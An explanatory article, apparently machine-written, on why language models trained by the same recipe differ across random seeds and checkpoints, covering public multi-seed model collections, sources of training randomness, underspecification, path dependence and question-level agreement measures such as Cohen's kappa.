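# How Language Models Trained by the Same Recipe Come to Behave Differently: Training Seeds and Checkpoints

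## What a recipe, a run and a checkpoint are

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Before training starts, a pseudo-random number generator sets the network's weights, the numbers that training will adjust, to small random values. The generator also shuffles the training text. A developer who trains the same network twice on the same text with the same settings, but starts the generator from a different number each time, gets two different models. They usually get similar average scores on standard tests, but they can answer individual questions differently, show different social biases or refuse different requests. A model also changes during training, so a trait that a researcher finds at the end may have been weaker or absent halfway through.

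Much research on language models overlooks this. Studies usually measure a trait in a released model and report the result as a fact about how such models are made. *Coopshift* (2026), for example, draws a general conclusion about how post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant) affects cooperation between models. Its main comparison uses 21 released models from seven families, with one model per family from each of three stages. An effect that appears in all seven families is unlikely to be an accident of one. But if cooperation falls in one family after a certain stage, a single model per stage is not enough to tell whether it would fall again if the developers repeated that stage.

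Researchers rely on single runs mainly because training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests whether a warm-up on artificial data helps a model before it trains on ordinary text, reports one run for most of its configurations. One part of its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens (word pieces) of training. The project did two more runs only for the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that "Recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, so B is worse" is a sound inference only if a second run of A would score x again. The project had been comparing single runs this way without ever checking that assumption.

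### The vocabulary

A *recipe* is everything the developer fixes before training: the architecture of the network, the data, the objective, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the order of the stages. For example, the research group EleutherAI trained a family of models called Pythia. The recipe for its 410-million-parameter model specifies a transformer of that size, a collection of English documents called the Pile, and 143,000 optimization steps with 1,024 sequences of text in each.

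A *run* is one execution of a recipe, or of a named stage of it, from start to finish. EleutherAI ran the 410-million-parameter recipe once, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs, making ten. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's pseudo-random choices, and these ten runs use seeds 0 to 9. A *checkpoint* is the model's weights as saved at one point in a run. For example, the run with seed 3 has one checkpoint after 1,000 steps and another after 143,000.

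The *base model* is the model at the end of pretraining, the long stage in which the network learns to predict ordinary text. Many recipes now end pretraining with a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected, higher-quality text. *Post-training* is all the training after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. An answer might earn a high reward because a program confirmed its solution to a mathematics problem, for example. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through these stages. OLMo 2 7B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), went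 through SFT, then DPO, then RL. Apertus 1.5 8B went through RL before DPO and had an additional final alignment stage, so the order of stages is part of the recipe.

Two models that share a base model form a *same-base pair*. For example, Ai2 post-trained the "Think" version of Olmo 3 7B, for explicit reasoning, and the "Instruct" version, for conversation, from the same base. Two models whose bases come from different pretraining runs of one recipe form a *same-recipe pair*. A researcher could make one by fine-tuning the Pythia models pretrained with seeds 1 and 2 on the same set of conversations. Comparing a same-base pair cannot show the effects of chance in pretraining, because both models start from the same pretraining run. This matters most for *dispositions* (what a model tends to do in a kind of situation, as opposed to what it is able to do), because some dispositions may already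 be present in the base.

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), a recipe $\mathcal{R}$ defines a probability distribution over models, and a checkpoint $h$ is a single draw from it, $h \sim \mathcal{R}$. The paper's definition of a recipe is a little broader than most. It includes the software environment and a "randomness policy" that lists which random choices may vary from run to run. Under this definition, the same training procedure applied to new data is a new recipe.

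They also surveyed the model cards (documentation pages) of fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face in October 2026. Of 198 cards in a random sample, 110 listed a fixed seed, and in 92 of those the seed was 42, usually the training library's default. Three cards reported results from more than one run. None of the 98 cards they examined from the most downloaded models did. So a reader can often find the seed of the released run, but can almost never find what results another seed would have given.

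### Artifact and procedure

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an *artifact*, which is one trained model, from the *procedure* that produced it (the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function). The paper studied BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT's performance, but most published results relied on a few downloadable checkpoints, so it was hard to know how much of BERT's success came from its design and how much from the peculiarities of one set of weights.

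In their notation, $L(s)$ is the expected score of the model that seed $s$ produces. A claim about an artifact concerns $L(s)$ for one particular $s$, while a claim about the procedure concerns the distribution of $L(S)$ when $S$ is a random seed, naturally summarized by its average, $\theta = \mathbb{E}[L(S)]$. One run gives one estimate of $\theta$ but no information about how much runs vary around it. Adding test questions doesn't help measure that variation, because it only makes the estimate of $L(s)$ for that one run more precise.

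Besides a procedure's average score, one might want to know the probability that a new run falls below some required score, which is what Choi and colleagues care about. They used one recipe to train a detector of invented answers many times. Most runs did very well, but about one in five fell short, several of them near chance. Hardly any run scored near the mean, which lay between these two groups.

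Many questions are about a single trained model. A company deciding whether to deploy a model it has downloaded needs to know only about that model. Several runs are needed when someone will train again, as a fine-tuning service does for each customer, or when a researcher wants to claim that a feature of the training caused the trait.

The same training procedure can produce different models because many models satisfy the training objective about equally well, much as a system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions. This is called *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training returns an arbitrary one of these models, and that models that perform equally well on data like the training data can behave very differently on other data.

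### Runs, checkpoints and sampled answers

Readers can easily confuse several kinds of variation that have different causes. Suppose checkpoint $t$ of run $r$ refuses a certain request with probability $p(r,t)$. Variation between runs is the difference in $p$ across runs at the same point in training, such as the last step. Change between checkpoints is the change in $p$ within a single run as $t$ increases.

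Sampled answers vary even when training is held fixed, because a chatbot normally draws each next word at random from the probabilities that the model computes. A checkpoint that refuses a request with probability $p = 0.3$ will therefore refuse on some tries and comply on others, although its weights stay the same. If a researcher draws $k$ answers, the share of refusals has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For ten answers this is about 0.14, so two refusals in one batch and four in the next would not be unusual. A thousand answers reduce the error to about 0.014, which gives a precise estimate of $p$ for that checkpoint but doesn't show what $p$ would have been under another seed.

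*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how to separate the two. The project turned sampling off by using greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next word, and changed the training seed while keeping the benchmark, data, settings and number of steps constant. Any spread in the scores therefore came from training, and it was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually reported for evaluations. A benchmark also has a limited number of *items* (single questions or prompts), and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. Strictly, *between-run variation* is what remains among runs of one recipe after subtracting all such measurement noise.

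It is also a mistake to treat checkpoints of one run as repetitions. They all descend from the same initial weights, and each later checkpoint has been trained on every batch of text used for the earlier ones. If an accident of the starting point produced a trait, the trait may well appear in every checkpoint, so finding it in twenty of them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Changing the seed means different things in different studies. In the PolyPythias and the MultiBERTs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the makeup or order of the training batches. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) changes only the initial weights and keeps the data order fixed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses three seeds to choose test passages and the directions that the experimenters inject into a model's internal activity.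 The model's initial weights stay the same, so the three seeds produce three versions of a test and provide no evidence about a second run of the recipe.

### The public collections

Few laboratories can afford to train a model ten times, so most research on variation between runs relies on a handful of public collections of trained models, each with different limitations.

The MultiBERTs are 25 runs of BERT-Base, each two million steps long, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original BERT exactly because its training data was no longer available, and they also changed the sequence length and the number of steps, so the original does not count as another run of the same recipe. On a couple of benchmarks it falls outside the range of the 25 runs, which either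 chance or the changed recipe could explain. BERT is also a poor stand-in for a chatbot because it fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

For models that do write continuations, the oldest set comes from Mistral, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) unrelated to the French company. Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five models with the GPT-2 Small architecture (124 million parameters) and five with the GPT-2 Medium architecture (355 million), each with its own seed, and saved 610 checkpoints per run. At first only a subset was public because the full set took up 22 terabytes. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now links to all ten models, with checkpoints stored as branches. One of the medium runs, seed 21, has a known fault, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used four seeds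 at each size.

The PolyPythias offer a better balance, with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and 154 checkpoints per run. The checkpoints come at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power to go further. The seed changes both the initial weights and the makeup of the batches, so comparing the ten runs cannot separate the two effects.

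*DataDecide* (2025) deliberately varies the training data. It covers 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with more than 30,000 checkpoints in all. Each combination of corpus and size has three seeds, so a researcher can check whether changing the corpus makes more difference than changing the seed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much models from one recipe vary, and the set of released checkpoints is incomplete. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) notes that, for all three seeds, the last released checkpoints of the 750-million-parameter models come from about 41 percent of the way through the planned training.

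There is less evidence for models closer in size to useful assistants. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens and saved 21 checkpoints of each, but did not release them. Other researchers can use the published results but cannot run new tests on the models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also draws on a newer family, Delphi, whose members differ only in seed.

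Ai2's OLMo releases, by contrast, include many checkpoints at every stage of training but usually only one run per recipe. OLMo 2 is a partial exception. According to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, Ai2 ran the main stage of pretraining once at each size, but repeated mid-training with different data orders at three of the sizes. At 1 billion parameters, it ran this stage three times and released the model from seed 42. At 7 billion, it averaged the weights of three runs, and at 13 billion, it averaged the weights of four, one of which used three times as much text as the others. The finished 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are therefore not checkpoints of any run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which follows biases from stage to stage, had to pick one of the averaged runs at each of these two sizes to represent them all.

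Ai2's *Olmo 3* followed in November 2025, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 (2026) then released Olmo Hybrid with its base, SFT and DPO stages. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) came close to a second run of the 7B model. They repeated its pretraining and mid-training on Google's hardware, and their training loss tracked Ai2's over about 5.9 trillion tokens. Their recipe was similar but not identical, because they simplified the learning-rate schedule and used the publicly released version of the data. They started from Ai2's initial weights, so the match doesn't show much about what would happen with a new seed. They also began a run from new random weights, and its loss tracked the published loss too, but they stopped it after 3.5 percent of the training.

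The newest release is Olmicro, from November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained by one three-stage recipe, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It describes one model at each size and no repeated seeds. The release includes what Ai2 calls shorter architecture experiments, but these change the recipe. A Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Olmicro* (2026), adds that the technical report gives results for SFT and RL, but that the release does not include the post-trained models.

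| Collection | Described by | Contents | What varies between runs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | Sellam and colleagues | 25 runs of BERT-Base; 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five | Initial weights and data order | Anything about models that write text, or about other sizes |
| Mistral GPT-2 | Stanford CRFM | 10 runs: five at 124M parameters, five at 355M; 610 checkpoints each | Seed | Spread at larger sizes; one medium run is faulty |
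| PolyPythias | van der Wal and colleagues | 10 seeds at each of five sizes, 14M to 410M; 154 checkpoints per run | Initial weights and batch makeup together | Which of the two causes a difference; abilities that need a larger model |
| DataDecide | *DataDecide* | 25 corpora, 14 sizes up to 1B, three seeds; over 30,000 checkpoints | Corpus, size and seed | A precise spread for any one recipe |
| Ten 7B runs | Madaan and colleagues | 10 runs, 21 checkpoints each, not public | Initial weights only | Effects of data order; anything outside the published figures |
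| OLMo 2 | Ai2 | One main pretraining run per size; mid-training repeated at 1B, 7B and 13B | Data order in mid-training | Chance in the main stage of pretraining |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 7B and 32B; checkpoints from pretraining through post-training | Post-training recipe | Spread between pretraining runs |
| Olmicro | Ai2 | Five base models, 275M to 2.7B; 1,707 intermediate checkpoints | Size only | Spread between runs; effects of post-training |

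The collections with many pretraining seeds contain small base models, while the OLMo releases that include assistants have one main pretraining run per size. To measure how much refusals depend on the pretraining seed, researchers have to post-train several base models from the first group themselves, and those models are too small to make very capable assistants. Olmicro may reduce the compute needed to produce assistants from many pretraining seeds. According to Ai2, pretraining the 275-million-parameter model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. The data and code are public, so anyone with such a machine could train ten seeds in about ten days. A single run at 2.7 billion parameters takes a week on 16 such machines.

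## How two runs of the same recipe come to differ

A seed controls the initial weights and the order of the training text, and may also control noise deliberately added during training. Parallel hardware causes rounding differences that no seed controls. Each of these differences can be tiny, so a full explanation must also cover how training enlarges them and why further training does not always remove them.

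### Where chance enters

The initial weights have to be random. If all the neurons in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive the same updates and remain copies of one another. A typical recipe draws each weight from a bell curve centered on zero, with a width the recipe specifies, and the seed determines which values are drawn.

Each training step starts from the weights that earlier batches produced, so the same batches in a different order lead to different weights. Many recipes also pack the text by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. If the shuffle comes before the packing, a new order changes which documents share a sequence and where the cuts fall. An article kept whole in one run may be split in another, with its two halves appearing thousands of steps apart.

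Some recipes add dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Published code doesn't always use the seed to control every random choice. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which concerns models that take both images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and the dropout but was not passed to the function that shuffles the data. All three runs in each comparison therefore trained on the same batches in the same order, so the spread in their results doesn't include any effect of data order.

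Rounding is harder to control. In double precision, a number format with 53 significant binary digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. None of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has an exact binary form, so the computer rounds each of them, then rounds again after every addition. The total rounding error depends on which two numbers it adds first. A training step adds up a great many numbers. For example, each processor computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) for its share of the batch, and the system then sums these gradients, sometimes in an order that depends on which processor finishes first. Much of this arithmetic uses formats far coarser than double precision, such as the common bfloat16 format, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits.

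*The FID Lottery* (2026) isolated the effect of rounding by retraining an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only the order of summation varied. This alone made the final weights differ by about 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, and by 33 percent in one run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that language models pretrained again from the same seed resemble the original only slightly more than models pretrained from a new seed do.

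Reinforcement learning adds another kind of chance, because the model generates its own training data. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, two succeed, and both happen to start with a table. Training makes answers like these more likely, including their tables, even if the tables had nothing to do with the success. The next batch of answers then contains more tables, and so more of the rewarded answers have them too. In another run, the first successful answers might have no tables, and the habit might never start. Rounding can also make runs differ here, since a slightly different probability can change which word the model samples and therefore the rest of the answer.

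The effects of different sources of randomness may overlap, so that together they produce less variation between runs than they would if they acted independently. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent contributions would have given $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the gap could be due to chance. But *The FID Lottery* found a similar overlap among three sources of randomness in its image generators. Varying all three gave a standard deviation of 0.44 in the quality score, compared with the 0.50 that independent contributions would produce. The overlap would make sense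 if each source mostly acts by putting a run on a different path, because a second source would then add little variation.

Evidence on whether initial weights or data order matter more is mixed. In the image generators, the initial weights produced the larger spread. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked how much different kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage, using an additional set of 160-million-parameter PolyPythias in which only the initial weights or only the data order varies. Data order seemed to matter somewhat more.

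### How a small difference grows

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the ordinary randomness from training so that they could follow the effect of one small change. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, up to a chosen step, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly. Some changes imitated one extra training step on other data, and others moved the weights in random directions. They then trained both networks to the end, using the same batches in the same order and deterministic arithmetic. When they left the copy's weights unchanged, the two networks came out identical.

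They compared the finished networks in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights. That number alone is hard to interpret, because networks with quite different weights can compute much the same thing. So they also measured the *loss barrier*. Imagine moving in a straight line from one network's weights, $\theta$, to the other's, $\theta'$, and checking the training loss $\ell$ along the way. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends:

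$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\right]$$

If $B$ is near zero, the networks in between work about as well as the two networks at the ends. If $B$ is high, the runs have settled in separate regions of low loss, called basins.

At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to produce a barrier. This change was much smaller than the rounding noise on ordinary hardware, which helps explain why fixing every seed may not make a run repeatable. After 0.5 percent of training, about 125 of 25,000 steps, the same changes had much less effect. By the halfway point, only a very large change, a tenth the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. Ordinary training adds noise at every step, so real runs should diverge at least this much.

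The other two measures test whether the barriers arise only because the networks order their neurons differently. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and a straight line between them would then cross a barrier even though their function is identical. Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. A better matching method might have found an alignment that theirs missed. But the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barriers were higher, which suggests that the runs had learned different things.

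Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially here, although the name "butterfly effect" suggests they would, as small errors do in chaotic systems such as the weather. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity.

Pretrained networks tolerate much larger changes, but longer pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more repeatable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a MultiBERTs model from its checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. OLMo 1B showed a similar trend when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics from three points in its pretraining. These results average only two runs each, but they are a reason not to assume that a heavily pretrained base makes the outcome of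 post-training predictable.

### Four phases of agreement and disagreement

A barrier shows that two networks sit in different basins, but gives little idea of how differently they behave. For language models one can compare the predictions directly. Given the same text, each run assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one run's probabilities $p$ are from another's, $q$:

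$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The KL divergence between two runs is zero when they give every token the same probability. If only two tokens are possible, and one run gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the other gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx 0.51$.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, averaged this quantity over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and took its negative as their measure of convergence. They applied it to five seeds of the PolyPythias at each of the five sizes. Agreement between runs went through four phases:

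| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Nearly constant | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is, mostly regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | To use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Rises slowly, depending on size | To make better use of earlier text |

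The loss falls throughout, so in the third phase the runs become better at predicting text while becoming less like one another. They diverge because there are many partial ways to use context and each run starts with different ones, whereas word frequencies are simple and have essentially one right answer.

Model size matters most in the last phase, when runs of the larger models reconverge faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverge at all, and finish training about as far apart as they were before it began. The largest models compared have only 410 million parameters, so extending the trend to a modern assistant would be a guess. The result at that size may also understate the agreement among runs that trained normally, because the five seeds include seed 3, which *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* treats as a training failure.

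Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they tested whether models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The MultiBERTs also went through the last two phases, but their checkpoints start too late to show the first two. The learning rate rises during the early steps, when agreement changes fastest, so it may be a confound. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because the three smallest models share a learning rate and still differ in how much they converge.

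### A toy case of underspecification

The last phase raises the question of why more training doesn't bring all runs together. A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows one reason. Suppose that it predicts $ax_1+bx_2$, and that in every training example $x_1=x_2=1$ and the right answer is 1. The loss is then

$$L(a,b)=(a+b-1)^2.$$

Any pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the two slopes are equal:

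$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2(a+b-1).$$

Therefore $a$ and $b$ move by the same amount at every step, so their difference $a-b$ never changes. From $(0,0)$ the sum has to rise by 1, so each weight gains 0.5 and training ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. From $(3,-1)$ the sum has to fall by 1, and training ends at $(2.5,-1.5)$. In general, if the starting difference is $d$, training ends at $a=(1+d)/2$ and $b=(1-d)/2$.

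Both runs fit the training data perfectly, and no further example of the same kind would tell them apart. But on an input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 2.5. The predictions differ because training determined only the sum of the weights and left the difference between them at its starting value.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models with three data orders and five sets of initial weights. Changing the data order affected accuracy on data of a different kind from the training data about as much as changing the initial weights did. Neither change affected accuracy on data like the training data.

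A recipe can also include a term that gradually removes the effect of the starting weights, such as a small penalty for large weights, $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$. With this penalty, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference $a-b$ by $1-2\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the difference takes about 350 steps to halve, while the model fits the training data in about 20. Both runs eventually get very close to $(0.5,0.5)$, but a developer who stops training when the loss looks good would still get two different models.

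Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, also found that image classifiers can fit their training data without forgetting their initial weights. They varied the scale of those weights and trained with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate. Every network reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on its training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. Under the same conditions, Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. A well-tuned recipe, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, removed it.

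Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative and a weight penalty, which is some reason to expect training to erase much of the effect of the initial weights. But the scale of those weights is part of the recipe, so two runs of the same recipe share it. Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each scale, and training can erase the effect of the scale while the particular random draw still affects which examples a network gets wrong.

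### Traces of the initial weights

The random draw of initial weights leaves a detectable trace in language models. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, gave untrained models 10,000 strings of random tokens and recorded which token each model predicted as most likely to come next. Each model's predictions strongly favored certain tokens even though its weights were random, and the favored tokens depended on the seed.

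Two runs can differ before training begins, because a transformer's random initial weights already make it favor some tokens over others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. The activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the internal representations of unrelated texts toward a common direction. Attention, which in an untrained model roughly averages over the preceding tokens, strengthens the effect. The random weights determine the direction, and the model favors tokens whose vectors point that way. In an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one seed made the same token the top prediction for 10.2 percent of long random inputs, compared with about 0.002 percent if all tokens were equally likely. Another seed favored a different token. The preference was far weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style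 model, where no token was the top prediction for even 0.1 percent of inputs.

Training overwrites most of this. Tong and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting weights by checking how similarly both ranked the random inputs for a given token. The correlation was about 0.006, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. But it stayed above chance throughout training and seemed to level off rather than fade to zero. They also trained four models on about 10 billion tokens, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. A statistical test matched each trained model to its own starting weights and found no match in any of the pairs they tried that combined a model with another model's starting weights.

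In the conference version of the paper, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these biases "weak in magnitude", which seems right, because the test needs thousands of meaningless inputs to detect them. The test is useful for showing that one model descends from another, but a correlation of 0.006 on random tokens is no evidence that the initial weights influence how often a model refuses a request.

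Differences between seeds can also appear in ordinary writing. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on exactly the same data and found that it can be possible to identify which model wrote a text, even when the models differ only in seed. Runs can therefore acquire recognizable habits, but this result doesn't show that the habits come from the initial weights.

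### The dispute over path dependence

*Path dependence* is how much the outcome of training depends on accidents along the way. If it is low, the recipe determines nearly everything of interest about the final model, regardless of the order in which a run learned things, but if it is high, early accidents have lasting effects on behavior. The butterfly experiments don't show how high it is, because two runs can end up in different basins and still give nearly the same answers.

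The main argument for low path dependence in pretraining is that the corpus is huge and well shuffled, so no single batch has much influence, and every run is trained to match the same distribution of text. If all runs matched it perfectly, they would make the same predictions. The faster reconvergence of larger models and the regular timing of learning are both consistent with low path dependence. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found the same broad sequence of stages in all the runs it examined except the failed one, whether the initial weights or the data order varied. Later training may also replace whatever a run learned first with something more efficient, in which case early chance differences would have little lasting effect.

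Those who expect high path dependence can accept most of this and reply that it concerns average behavior on ordinary text, which the loss constrains tightly. Elsewhere, a solution that a run finds early can block others that would have worked equally well, because once it has reduced the loss, little gradient is left to push the network toward them. In the toy case, the gradient vanishes as soon as the sum is right, whatever the difference is. Reinforcement learning seems even more prone to path dependence, because early lucky answers shape the data for the next round.

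It is easier to show that random variation in training affects a model's behavior than to show that it doesn't. One clear, repeatable disagreement between models trained with different seeds is enough to show that some behavior depends on it. To show that none does, a researcher would have to establish that two models agree on practically every input that matters, and similar benchmark scores fall well short of that.

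If training is highly path dependent, a lab that copied another's recipe exactly might still get a model with different dispositions. A check or correction early in training could also have lasting value if traits persist once a run has acquired them. High path dependence doesn't guarantee that they will, because a trait could differ between runs and still change late in each of them.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the same model. When Fehlauer and colleagues sorted tokens by frequency, the runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, the runs differed more at the end of training than at the start. The training text contains much more evidence about what follows common words than about what follows rare ones, and chance has more influence where evidence is scarce. Evidence could also be scarce for many of an assistant's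 dispositions, such as how it responds to an unusual request.

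## Similar average scores, different individual answers

Pretraining runs of the same recipe usually get benchmark scores within a point or two of each other, but their answers to individual questions differ much more. The average only counts correct answers, so two runs can get the same score by answering different questions correctly.

### Measuring agreement question by question

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They could have anywhere from 40 to 70 correct answers in common. Suppose both are right on 55 questions, each is right alone on another 15, and both are wrong on the last 15, where they choose the same wrong option 5 times. The models then give the same answer to 60 questions and different answers to 40, although their scores are identical.

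Some of this agreement would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree. The chance term, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each picked answers at random, choosing each letter as often as it does now. If both models choose A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each, $p_e=4\times0.25^2=0.25$ and $\kappa=(0.60-0.25)/0.75\approx0.47$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

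The result depends on what counts as agreement. If a researcher recorded only whether each answer was right, the same two models would match on 70 questions. Chance agreement would be $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, and kappa would drop to about 0.29.

High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If both score 95 percent, they must both be right on at least 90 percent of the questions. Models with lower scores can disagree more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuning runs that each score 60 percent but give the same answer to only 20 percent of the questions. That is the smallest overlap possible at those scores, so it is better read as a worst case than a typical one.

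### Ten seeds at five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias on eight benchmarks. At each size, accuracy was generally consistent across the ten seeds, and larger models did better. But on half of the benchmarks, models of every size scored about as well as random guessing. We can learn little about seeds from those four, because runs that score near chance will have similar scores whether or not they have learned similar things.

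Kappa here measures agreement between each run's answers and those of the seed-0 run of the same size. On two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and SciQ, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If the models chose each of four options equally often, two runs with a kappa of 0.5 would give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions.

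Accuracy had only begun to rise at the early peak, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers. The peak therefore probably doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things. Shared wrong answers would fit the early phase in which models have learned little more than how common each word is, since such a model might pick whichever option contains the most common words.

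Kappa stayed flat during the phase in which Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger models' predictions slowly reconverge. The two results are compatible because kappa depends only on which option each run ranks highest, and two runs' probabilities can move closer together without changing that. Kappa was also measured on exam questions, while Fehlauer and colleagues used ordinary text.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's final answers with its answers at earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000, kappa was about 0.5, roughly the same as between finished runs with different seeds.

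Models with different recipes can also have similar scores and different answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared released models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. Any two models that scored above 60 percent gave different answers on 16 to 38 percent of the questions. Those models differ in data and design as well as seed, so the figures don't show how often two strong models trained by the same recipe would give different answers.

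Runs look more alike inside the network. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text, from the models' internal representations. The amount of information they could recover was similar across seeds and changed in much the same way during training at every size. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) examined which parts of a document receive the most attention in each of the 50 runs, and compared each run with the average of the other nine at its size. Agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.78 at 14 million parameters and 0.94 at 410 million. Two individual runs would agree less, because averaging nine runs removes most of their individual differences. Even runs that attend to the same words may give different answers.

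### Two runs that went wrong

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were the only outliers among the 50 runs. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the mean for that model size, using the four benchmarks on which all the models beat chance. These two runs were also the only ones with loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the training loss.

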